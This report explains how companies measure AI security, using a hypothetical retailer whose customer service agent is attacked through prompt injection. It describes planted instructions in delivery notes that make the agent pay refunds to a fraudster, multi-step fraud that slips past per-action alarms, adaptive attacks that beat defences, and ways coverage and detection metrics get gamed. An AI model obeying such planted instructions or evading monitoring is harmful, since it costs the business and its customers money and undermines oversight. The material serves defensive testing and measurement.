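Nine of the ten systems have been tested, so simple testing coverage is 90%. Risk-weighted coverage counts possible losses instead of systems. The tested systems account for $50,000 of the $350,000 in possible losses, so risk-weighted coverage is 14%. The untested system is the most dangerous, accounting for the other $300,000, but a reader who sees only the 90% figure would not know this.

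Companies often weight systems by risk scores instead of money, which makes the result depend on the choice of scale. If the agent scores 5, the ordering assistant 2 and the other tools 1 each, weighted coverage is 10/15, or 67%. On a ten-point scale with scores of 10, 3 and 1, coverage for the same retailer is 11/21, or 52%. A score of 4 doesn't mean a system is twice as risky as one that scores 2. NIST's guide does not count such scores as measurements, because the numbers have no fixed meaning outside the scheme that produced them.

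Dollar estimates of losses are also partly guesswork, and they leave out harm that is hard to price, such as leaking a customer's address to a violent former partner. But other people can check them. The finance department can dispute the figure of 3,000 conversations, for example, while nobody can say much about whether the agent deserves a score of 5.

A weighted percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to testing. If engineers limit the agent's refunds to $10,000 a day, the total possible loss drops to $60,000 and weighted testing coverage rises from 14% to 83% with no new tests. The retailer is much safer, but it has learned nothing new about how the agent responds to attacks. A clearer report would give the possible loss through untested systems, which has fallen from $300,000 to $10,000 a day, and name those systems.

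### Installed controls and working controls

A control may be present on a system without doing its job. The retailer's filter for customer messages might run in a trial mode that records suspicious messages but lets them through. It might check the website's chat window but not the mobile app, or its logs might go to a folder nobody opens. In each case, the filter would still count towards coverage if the data source were a list of software licences.

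Auditors often find this gap in ordinary IT. In a 2026 audit, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told the department to improve its monitoring "to ensure controls operate as intended for all systems" (VA OIG, 2026).

A written policy is often the weakest kind of AI control. It can apply to every AI system from the day the company issues it, so policy coverage can be 100% even if every employee ignores the policy. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope sponsored, found that 31% of organisations rely mainly on written policies and employees' compliance to enforce AI security. Another 11% have no enforcement, and 23% enforce their rules at the moment a person or agent acts. Netskope sells products for this last kind of enforcement.

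The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals found a similar gap for agents. Two thirds said they had clear guardrails on what agents may do, but when an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% automatically block the action, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Approval can stop an out-of-scope action, such as a refund, if the person checks it closely, but a log entry only records it.

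A company that counts a quick automated scan as a test may have high testing coverage and still have serious flaws it doesn't know about. Cobalt surveyed 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 78% of security teams had experienced critical false negatives from automated scanners, meaning that the scanner missed a serious flaw. One miss is enough to put a team in that group, so the figure is not the share of scans that fail. Cobalt also sells penetration tests by human experts, so it benefits from doubts about automation. Whatever kind of test a company uses, coverage shows only that the test took place, not whether the system resisted the attacks.

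The retailer can check monitoring directly. Once a week, the security team could put a harmless planted instruction in the delivery notes of a dummy order, and count a system as monitored only if the alarm reaches the person on duty. If six of the ten systems send logs but the alarm works for only four, coverage is 40% rather than 60%. The lower figure is closer to an effectiveness measure in NIST's sense, and it falls automatically when something breaks.

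### Raising coverage without improving security

The quickest way to raise coverage is to shrink the denominator. Suppose the retailer monitors six of its ten systems, and someone decides that three of the other four are parts of one product. The register now has eight entries, and monitoring coverage rises from 60% to 75%.

Coverage can mislead without any dishonesty, because it depends on how an organisation counts its AI systems. The IRS listed a tool that translates old computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code as one entry, although they run independently. GAO thought they should be separate, while IRS officials argued that staff used both in the same "use case scenario". The definition of AI can also affect the count. Federal guidance required agencies to list all regression models, a common type of statistical formula, in 2023 but not in 2024. If a company drops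 its simplest models from the register, its coverage may rise or fall sharply, depending on how many of them it monitored.

Searching for unknown tools can lower coverage. When the retailer logs 45 of the 60 tools on its register, coverage is 75%. If the security team finds 15 more tools, coverage falls to 45/75, or 60%, even though the company can now investigate or block them. A CISO whose bonus depends on the percentage therefore has an incentive not to search. The retailer should report the number of newly found tools separately and expect it to be high in the first few months.

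Teams can also meet a coverage target by choosing the easiest systems. Testing eight writing and meeting tools may take two days, while testing the customer service agent properly takes three weeks, because somebody has to build a copy of the order system to attack. A team with two days left in the quarter will test the eight tools.

Reporting "45 of 60" instead of "75%" makes some of these changes visible, because readers can see the 60 become 50. When a definition changes, the retailer can calculate the figure both ways for one quarter, so nobody mistakes the new definition for progress. An internal auditor can also pick ten of the 45 tools counted as monitored at random and ask to see yesterday's logs for each. If two have none, roughly nine of the 45 probably shouldn't be counted, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be twice that.

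## How is detection time measured for AI incidents?

Detection time measures how long it takes someone to notice that an AI system has gone wrong, whereas monitoring coverage measures how many systems someone watches. The start and end of that period are both harder to identify for an AI agent than for a website that crashes.

### Six timestamps

Suppose a fraudster finds wording that makes the online retailer's AI customer service agent pay other customers' refunds into the fraudster's account. Six timestamps record what happens next.

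| Timestamp | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first harmful or unauthorised action | Friday 14:00: the first wrong refund |
| First recorded signal | The first alarm, complaint or log entry that points to a problem | Friday 16:00: a customer writes to ask where her refund went |
| Recognition | Somebody declares an incident | Saturday 10:00: security staff match the complaint to the refund records |
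| Decision to stop | Somebody with the authority decides to stop the system | Saturday 10:30 |
| Actual stop | The last harmful action ends | Saturday 10:50: the last refund in the payment queue goes out |
| Recovery | The system is back in service with the weakness fixed | Monday 15:00 |

The usual measures are differences between two timestamps. The losses below assume the worst case from earlier, $300,000 a day or $12,500 an hour.

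| Measure | Calculation | Result | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Recognition − start | 20 hours | $250,000 |
| Time to contain | Actual stop − recognition | 50 minutes | $10,400 |
| Time to halt (part of time to contain) | Actual stop − decision to stop | 20 minutes | $4,200 |
| Recovery time | Recovery − actual stop | 52 hours 10 minutes | None to the fraudster |

The mean time to detect is the total detection time for all incidents in a period, divided by the number of incidents. The mean times to contain and to halt are calculated the same way. The abbreviation MTTR is best avoided because the R can stand for respond, repair, resolve or recover, and two companies may use it for different intervals.

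In this example, a perfect off switch would have saved the retailer $4,200. If customer service had passed the complaint to security on Friday at 16:00, and security had recognised the problem at once, the retailer would have saved $225,000.

The choice of starting point can change the measured detection time more than anything the security team does. Suppose the agent became easy to fool at 14:00 on Wednesday, when the developer updated the model, and the problem was detected at 10:00 on Saturday. Detection took 68 hours counted from the update, 20 hours from the first wrong refund, and 18 hours from the complaint. It took ten minutes counted from 9:50 on Saturday, when the person on duty opened the complaint.

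The ten-minute figure is the easiest to produce, because ticketing software records when somebody opens a ticket. But Nguyen and Chuvakin (2022), who both work on security at Google, warn in *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations* that teams which treat the time to address an alert as detection time, and push analysts to shorten it, end up missing attacks. The retailer should count from the first wrong refund, because the losses start there. It can report the two days between the update and that refund separately, as the time the agent was exposed.

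Investigators usually have to work out afterwards, from logs, when an incident started, and they can't if the logs don't go back far enough. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It describes intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days at companies where the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. Such a company may date the intrusion to its oldest surviving trace and report a detection time of 90 days or less. To date an incident involving an AI agent, the retailer needs old conversations, old versions of the system prompt and a record of which model was running.

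### Why AI incidents are easy to miss

A website crash produces an error, but a refund to the wrong person looks normal in the logs. The retailer can only catch it by checking outcomes, for example with a rule that raises an alarm when a refund goes to a bank account that doesn't match the original payment.

The evidence may also be in ordinary text. Most security tools look at logins, files and network traffic, and would not flag a delivery note that asks for a refund. Moore (2026), in *The Metric AI Security is Missing*, argues that a company without model logs and records of the agent's tool use is "operating blind". He works for Exabeam, which sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, but his argument doesn't depend on that product. Only 31% of the organisations in IANS's survey logged prompts, so most of the others could not find the first conversation in which an agent followed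 an outsider's instructions.

Sometimes no single step in an incident is wrong. A fraudster could have the agent change the delivery address on an expensive order, wait for the parcel, and then have the agent refund the order as lost. The agent may do both of these things for honest customers every day. Only the sequence is suspicious, so an alarm has to be based on everything the agent did with one order, possibly across several conversations. The start of the incident is hard to date here too, because the address change only looks like the beginning of a fraud after the refund.

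The people who see the first sign often don't work in security. A product manager may notice that the agent is settling more refunds without human help and take it as good news. At the retailer, the complaint sat with customer service for 18 hours. Recording separate times for the first signal and for recognition of the incident shows this delay. The retailer needs a quicker way to pass on the signal it already has, rather than a new alarm.

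Agents also act faster than people can review. The retailer's agent handles 3,000 refund conversations a day, or about two a minute. If each takes two minutes to review, reading them all would keep just over four reviewers busy around the clock. Most companies do less than this. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said that humans step in only after an alert. Another 20% didn't know.

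Reviewing actions after the fact limits how short detection time can be. Suppose support staff read a random 5% of the previous day's refunds every morning. If the agent made 20 wrong refunds that day, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and staff must still recognise it as wrong. If a fraud stops at five refunds, the chance falls to 23%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find slow, repeated problems, but it is a poor defence against fast ones, so the retailer also needs automatic limits.

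### What an average hides

Suppose the retailer has five AI incidents in a year and detects them after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 hours. The mean detection time is 20 hours, which isn't close to any of the five. The median, the middle value, is 3 hours, which is close to the four shorter times but would be the same if the longest had been 900 hours. At $12,500 an hour, the 90-hour incident accounts for $1,125,000 of the $1,250,000 in possible losses.

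Nguyen and Chuvakin make the same point about alerts. An average response time of 20 minutes might mean that every alert takes about 20 minutes, or that nearly all take five minutes and one takes six hours. They think the slow one probably concerned the most dangerous activity. Google's detection teams therefore track the 5th and 95th percentiles as well as averages. The retailer has only five incidents a year, so it can list all five detection times.

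Undetected incidents have no detection time, so they are missing from every average. Suppose a sixth incident has gone undetected for 200 days. The mean stays at 20 hours until the security team finds the incident, then jumps to 817 hours, or 34 days. The median rises only from 3 hours to 3.5. Moore expects response figures to get worse at first at companies that improve their monitoring of AI, because they begin to see incidents they would previously have missed.

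Grouping incidents by the month they began is misleading in a similar way. If the retailer reviews its figures on June 30, the data include an incident that began on June 1 only if somebody detected it within 30 days. Detection therefore looks faster in recent months than in older ones, even if it hasn't improved. The retailer can avoid this by using a fixed measure, such as the number of incidents detected within 24 hours, and by revising old figures when it finds old incidents.

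A mean is also easy to manipulate. If the security team files five trivial events as incidents, each with a detection time close to zero, the mean falls from 20 hours to 10. De Vesine and Luck of the software company Datadog warned in a conference talk for engineers that using mean recovery times for events as rare as incidents produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives".

### Can a company tell whether it has improved?

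Much of this criticism goes back to Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), a Google engineer's report on how companies time their outages. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) Davidovič used incident data from three companies to simulate buying a tool that makes every incident 10% shorter. The simulation repeatedly drew two groups of incidents and applied the reduction to one of them. Davidovič then checked whether the mean duration showed the improvement.

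According to FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, the mean got worse in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third. Slides by the incident researcher Courtney Nash (2022) show that these companies had 173, 103 and 609 incidents respectively in 2019, so the company with the most incidents had the most reliable mean. Davidovič also found that the mean could appear to improve or worsen greatly when nothing had changed, and concluded that such figures are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

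The cause is again the long tail, as with the retailer's 90-hour incident. One very long incident can outweigh dozens of short ones, and which quarter it falls in is largely luck. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* describes a similar pattern in a public database of more than 1,800 incident reports, where companies resolved 53% of incidents within two hours but a few took much longer.

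Lorin Hochstein's blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) simulates months of 25 incidents each, drawing all the incident times from one heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The first 12 monthly means seemed to show a setback in month three, steady improvement until month eight and a collapse in month 12, even though the distribution stayed the same. Hochstein concludes that trends in such means carry no useful information, but acknowledges that he has no proof that real incidents have tails as heavy as his simulated ones.

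Others defend measuring incident times, within limits. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff agrees that the ordinary mean misleads but asks how many incidents would be enough. This analysis uses the geometric mean, which gives one extreme value less influence. For five incidents, this is the fifth root of the five values multiplied together. The retailer's five incidents have a geometric mean of 4.6 hours. The table shows how often the simulation found a statistically significant improvement.

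| Incidents before, and again after | True reduction in duration | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data from before a change and 40 years from after it to confirm a 10% improvement in detection time, but it could confirm a halving with two years of data in total. The retailer has five AI incidents a year. With five incidents from before a change and five from after it, the same test would confirm a halving only about one time in eight.

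These simulations model outages. Detection times for attacks may well vary more, which would make the problem worse. In jabenninghoff's model, the median incident lasts 70 minutes and 95% end within about nine hours, while attackers who try to stay hidden can go undetected for months.

One conclusion is that a single company should not use its mean detection time to judge its security team from year to year. Comparisons across many companies are more promising if they all use the same timestamps, because together they have enough incidents. Another response is to time parts of the process that vary less. In *Going beyond MTTx and measuring “good” incident management*, Evans (2025) suggests keeping the mean times and adding other measures, including the time from the first alert until somebody is actively working on the problem. Evans co-founded incident.io, which sells software that records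 such times. The suggestion would help the retailer with slow responses to alerts, but not with incidents that trigger no alert.

### Planted test incidents

The retailer can get more data by creating harmless incidents. The weekly planted instruction that checks whether monitoring works can also measure detection time if somebody records when it was planted. Planted incidents avoid two of the difficulties with real ones, because the retailer knows exactly when each began and which ones nobody detected.

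Suppose the retailer plants one test a day for 90 days. Each is a dummy order with an instruction in the delivery notes for the agent to refund a test account. The people on duty don't know which orders are dummies. They recognise 60 of the 90 tests within an hour and another 20 within a week, and never notice the other ten.

The retailer can report that it detected 67% of the tests within an hour, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and that it missed 11% altogether. It can't calculate a mean, since the ten missed tests have no detection time, but it can calculate a median by counting those ten as longer than all the others. If the team detects 75 of 90 tests (83%) within an hour in the next quarter, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 100 times, so six months of testing would have shown an improvement that real incidents could not have shown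 in decades.

This calculation treats the 90 tests as independent. If they all use the same sentence, one new filter rule will catch them all, and the retailer has in effect run one test 90 times. The tester should vary the wording, the hour and the kind of harm. Some tests should run on a Friday evening, and some should spread a fraud over several permitted steps. The retailer could also bring in outsiders, whose ideas its own staff won't expect. Kutscher writes that Mandiant's testers now use prompt injection when clients ask them to attack their systems.

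Planted tests measure only how well the retailer detects attacks that somebody thought to plant. A real fraudster may find an attack that nobody imagined, and will try harder to look normal, so the figures for planted and real incidents should stay separate. The tests also take up the time of the staff on duty. A team can score well by making its alarms so sensitive that they go off constantly, so the number of false alarms should appear next to the detection figure.

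### What IBM and Mandiant have found

Two yearly reports supply most of the detection times that companies quote.

| Source | What it times | Latest figure | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Mean time to identify a data breach | 183 days | 181 days |
| IBM | Mean time to contain it after that | 64 days | 60 days |
| Mandiant | Median time an intruder is present before detection | 14 days | 11 days |

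IBM's latest figures cover breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The earlier figures are from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The total rose from 241 days to 247, which the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls the first increase after five consecutive years of improvement. IBM's own series shows a shorter run of improvement, as the total peaked at 287 days in 2021, stood at 277 in 2022 and 2023, and then fell for two years.

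A rise of six days is weak evidence that companies got slower, because IBM studies different organisations each year. Its 2025 report warns that margins of error can't be applied to the data because the sample was not scientific. IBM's researchers also think the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes.

IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 measure different things. IBM's figure is a mean, which a few very long breaches can pull up, while Mandiant's is a median. IBM also includes breaches that began with human error or an IT failure, which made up 49% of the total in its 2025 report, whereas Mandiant investigates intrusions. Long detection times also appear in Mandiant's data, where the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities.

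Both reports suggest that companies' own monitoring has improved. Organisations found the first evidence internally in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before. In IBM's 2025 report, security teams and their tools identified 50% of breaches, up from 42%. The other organisations learned of their breach from an outsider, and 19% of all organisations in the report heard from the attacker.

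Neither source has much detail on incidents like the retailer's, but IBM's 2025 report includes detection times for breaches involving shadow AI. These took 185 days to identify and 62 to contain. The total of 247 days was only six days above the 2025 average for all breaches. It is also the same as the 2026 average, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Security teams found 57% of the shadow AI breaches themselves, compared with 50% of all breaches, so the data don't show that shadow AI is especially hard to detect once it has caused a breach.

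According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five organisations in the latest study reported a breach of an AI model or application. Baker Donelson gives the share as 21%, up from 13%. But IBM counts only breaches that put confidential records at risk, so the study would leave out an incident in which an AI agent was tricked into paying refunds but exposed no one's data.

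Mandiant is more sceptical about the role of AI. Kutscher writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that basic human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions. But intruders have become faster at handing over access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. This typically took more than eight hours in 2022, while the median in 2025 was 22 seconds.

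Nguyen and Chuvakin describe a goal at Google of confirming a detection within an hour of the event, and ideally within five minutes. The retailer should base its agent's target on this goal rather than on either report's figures, because it could lose $4.2 million if it took the typical 14 days to detect the refund fraud.

### How quickly companies could stop an AI system

The most widely quoted figure about halting AI comes from the same 2026 ISACA poll. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% of respondents said they didn't know, 32% said within 60 minutes and 7% said longer. The announcement doesn't account for the other 5%. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

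The 56% is the share of respondents who didn't know how long a shutdown would take, not the share of companies that can't stop their AI. An auditor or privacy officer may not know, even if the engineer on duty could shut the system down in two minutes. Of the respondents who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less.

Those answers may be too optimistic, because few companies have practised. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which gives the full results of the same poll, found that 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Only 12% said they had such a process and tested it regularly. Even if that entire 12% were among the 32% who said they could halt a system within an hour, more than half of the 32% had no regularly tested process.

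ISACA's summary also doesn't specify when the hour begins. In the retailer's example, the retailer halted the agent 20 minutes after deciding to, 50 minutes after recognising the problem, and nearly 21 hours after the first wrong refund. It could honestly answer the question with any of these times.

The retailer can measure its own time to halt without waiting for an incident. Once a quarter, on a quiet morning, the customer service shift manager presses the switch without an engineer's help, and someone records the time until the last action finishes. The first result will probably be worse than expected, because refunds the agent has already approved keep leaving the payment queue after the agent stops. Engineers can then make the switch freeze the queue as well.

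## How do teams measure whether an AI system withstands attack?

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal. If the online retailer's security team tries 1,000 times to make the customer service agent issue a wrong refund and succeeds 12 times, the rate is 1.2%. A different test of the same agent could easily give 0% or 50%.

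### The choices behind the number

The retailer could count an attempt as successful when the agent agrees to a refund, when it calls the refund tool, or only when money reaches the wrong account. If ordinary code blocks half of the refunds that a fooled agent requests, the attack success rate is twice as high when measured by tool calls as when measured by payments.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and the agent's final answer hid this from the user. An agent that paid a retailer's money to a fraudster and openly said so would have passed, despite the loss.

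The attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, submitted about 68,000 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are based on all attempts. In a test of web-browsing agents, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered, since an agent that never opens the dangerous page hasn't shown that it can resist the attack.

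Results from one setting are a poor guide to results in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for attacks that arrived directly in the chat and higher ones for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The retailer's agent reads both chat messages and delivery notes, so its failure rate needs to be measured separately for each.

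A tester also has to decide whether the attacker adapts. Running a fixed list of attacks takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a real fraudster changes approach after each failure. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Their own participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than a forecast of how often real attacks work.

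### One model in September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its report on pre-release tests, shows how much these choices can change the result. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, tested the model with 1,804 attacks collected from its contests. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one try and 1.0% within 15 tries. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the chance within 15 tries was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its specific protection against prompt injection, while the other models ran as publicly available, with whatever safeguards that included.

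The same document has four more tests of Fable 5.1, in which the attacker got many tries at each scenario.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% |
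| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The 57% comes from an attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on. Anthropic calls this setup highly permissive and uses it as a stress test. The most relevant figure for the retailer is probably the 0.0% attack success rate within 15 tries in the benchmark's scenarios where an agent uses software tools. But those attacks weren't designed for the retailer's refund tool, so the retailer still has to run its own test.

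### A small rate and many tries

An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time on each try has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A fraudster can send the retailer's agent 100 messages in an afternoon, so "99% resistant" isn't much protection when a single success is enough.

In practice, repeated attack attempts are not independent. Gray Swan's test of an older model, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, found that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%.

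The difference arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the retailer's agent handles ten kinds of request, and attacks work 10% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine. The average rate is 1%. A fraudster who picks one kind at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding, because attacks never work on nine of the ten kinds. A fraudster who spreads the 100 tries evenly over all ten has a 65% chance. The retailer should therefore report the rate for each kind of request as well as the average, and fix the weak one first. It can also limit the number of tries, for example by sending a customer to a human after three suspicious messages.

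### What a clean result allows

If none of 300 test attacks succeeds, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only true success rates above about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, all 300 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit, so the retailer would need about 3,000 tests without a success to rule out rates above 0.1%.

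The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. By the same arithmetic, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of scenarios like these. The result is strong but falls short of a solution, and the calculation doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the test.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests are a fair sample. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a cybersecurity request as possibly dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the newer attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which would normally put the true rate below about 0.1%. But the filter had diverted roughly 64% of requests to the older model. These may well have included the most effective attacks, and the test didn't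 measure how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

### Guardrails and false alarms

A guardrail is a filter that blocks unsafe inputs, outputs or actions. It can miss an attack or wrongly flag a normal request. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. In a million requests that include ten attacks, it would catch 9.5 attacks on average and wrongly flag about 10,000 normal requests.

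| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Normal requests | 999,990 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, although both error rates sound low. The cause is that attacks are so rare.

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on the number of requests. The retailer's agent, which has 3,000 refund conversations a day, would get about 30 false alarms a day and one real alarm every five weeks. At two minutes each, the false alarms would take an hour a day to review. That is manageable, but a reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too. A company with a million requests a day would need more than 300 hours of review every day.

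Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch less than half an additional attack per million requests, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms. The retailer could also apply the guardrail only where an attack would be profitable. If 2% of conversations involve a refund to a new bank account, and all the attacks occur in those conversations, checking only those would leave about 200 false alarms and catch just as many attacks.

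Teams should report both the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless requests blocked, because a filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers both kinds of error for Claude Haiku 5.5. The model responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for its predecessor. These figures measure the model's own answers, not a separate filter, but the same trade-off applies. The harmless requests were about sensitive topics, so ordinary questions, such as those about parcels, should lead to far fewer refusals.

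The 95% figure can't be assumed to hold for other systems either. Against the newer automated attacker, Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the success rate per attempt by 80% for Claude Opus 5, from 90.9% to 18.2%, but by only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.5% to 15.8%. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resisted most of the attacks that the safeguards can detect. Even with the safeguards, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

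### Why results age

A model's measured resistance can fall without the model changing, because attacks improve. In the same 40 coding scenarios, an older automated attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5, and a newer one succeeded in 90.9%. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure was 4.8%. The new attacks probably explain most of the rise, though an older model also answered some of the requests in September.

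A new model can be better on one measure and worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models tested. An upgrade may also leave a system's weakest part in place. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 still routes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

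The retailer's own changes matter just as much. If engineers let the agent read photos of damaged parcels, attackers gain a new way in that earlier tests didn't cover.

### A test for every release

The retailer needs a test it can repeat whenever the model, instructions, tools or permissions change. The test could have five parts.

| Part | What the security team runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
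| Fixed attacks | The same 300 attempts every time | Whether this version is weaker than the last |
| New attacks | 100 attempts, replaced every quarter | Whether attackers have moved ahead |
| Human tester | Two days of attacks on a copy of the system, adapting after each failure | Weaknesses that neither list covers |
| Normal requests | 2,000 old customer messages with personal details removed | False alarms and wrong refusals |
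| Hard limits | A script that calls the refund tool directly, as a fooled agent would | Whether the code still stops large losses |

Only the fixed attacks allow a direct comparison over time, but engineers will gradually adjust the agent to pass them. When the team replaces the set of new attacks, it should also run the replacements on the old version of the agent, or it can't tell whether a worse score comes from a weaker agent or from better attacks. A small wording change in the agent's instructions need only trigger the automated parts of the test, since a human tester can't spend two days on every edit.

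The team should set the pass mark before testing, for example no more than three successes among the 300 fixed attempts and none against the hard limits. It shouldn't read much into small changes, because a rise from three successes to eight could easily be chance. It should also run each attack several times, since the agent may respond differently to the same text. If the 300 attempts are 100 attacks run three times each, 100 is the safer sample size for estimating how high the true success rate could be when no attack succeeds.

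Teams need to record the model version, instructions, safeguards and settings for every result. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled as not using a model's extended reasoning had used it, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the results in September.

### Testing the model and testing the system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes testing a model from testing the whole system around it, and argues that current practice concentrates too much on the model. Its system-level testing covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Testers ask at inception whether the task needs AI, and at retirement they check what happens to stored data and to other software that relied on the system.

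Anthropic's coding results support the distinction. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The 9.3% attack success rate is therefore almost no evidence about the new model. The risk is also lower in the many Anthropic products that run the extra safeguards, which cut the rate to 2.1% in this test. A buyer who looked only at tests of the new model would have missed the weakness, which was in how a safety filter passed requests to Opus 4.8.

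Majumdar and colleagues want the findings of model tests and system tests to guide each other. If the retailer's model test shows that the agent is easy to fool in one language, the system test should check what the agent can reach when fooled in that language. If the system test shows that the agent's login can open all orders, the model test should focus on attempts to access other customers' orders. The retailer can leave much of the model testing to the developer, but only the retailer can test its own refund tool.

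The paper presents an argument and a framework rather than an experiment. All seven stages would be too much for a security team of five. Such a team could start with design, deployment and maintenance, where a finding is most likely to change the agent's permissions.

### What testers and hosts owe each other

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI red teaming with the older practice of testing ordinary computer systems by attacking them. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and none of the AI papers described testers and their host agreeing on the terms of a test beforehand. Published papers may not reflect what companies do, but the gap suggests that AI testers could learn from conventional practice.

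The terms are called rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues set out duties for both sides, and the table applies them to the retailer.

| Matter | The retailer, as host | The testers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defines the goals, the likely attackers and the reports it wants | Advise from experience, then follow the rules and the retailer's priorities |
| Legal protection | Gives reasonable protection to testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
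| Disclosure | Sets a policy and allows publication after a grace period | Report flaws as the policy requires |
| Telling other affected companies | Decides who does this and keeps the testers informed | Do it if assigned, and otherwise consider following up |

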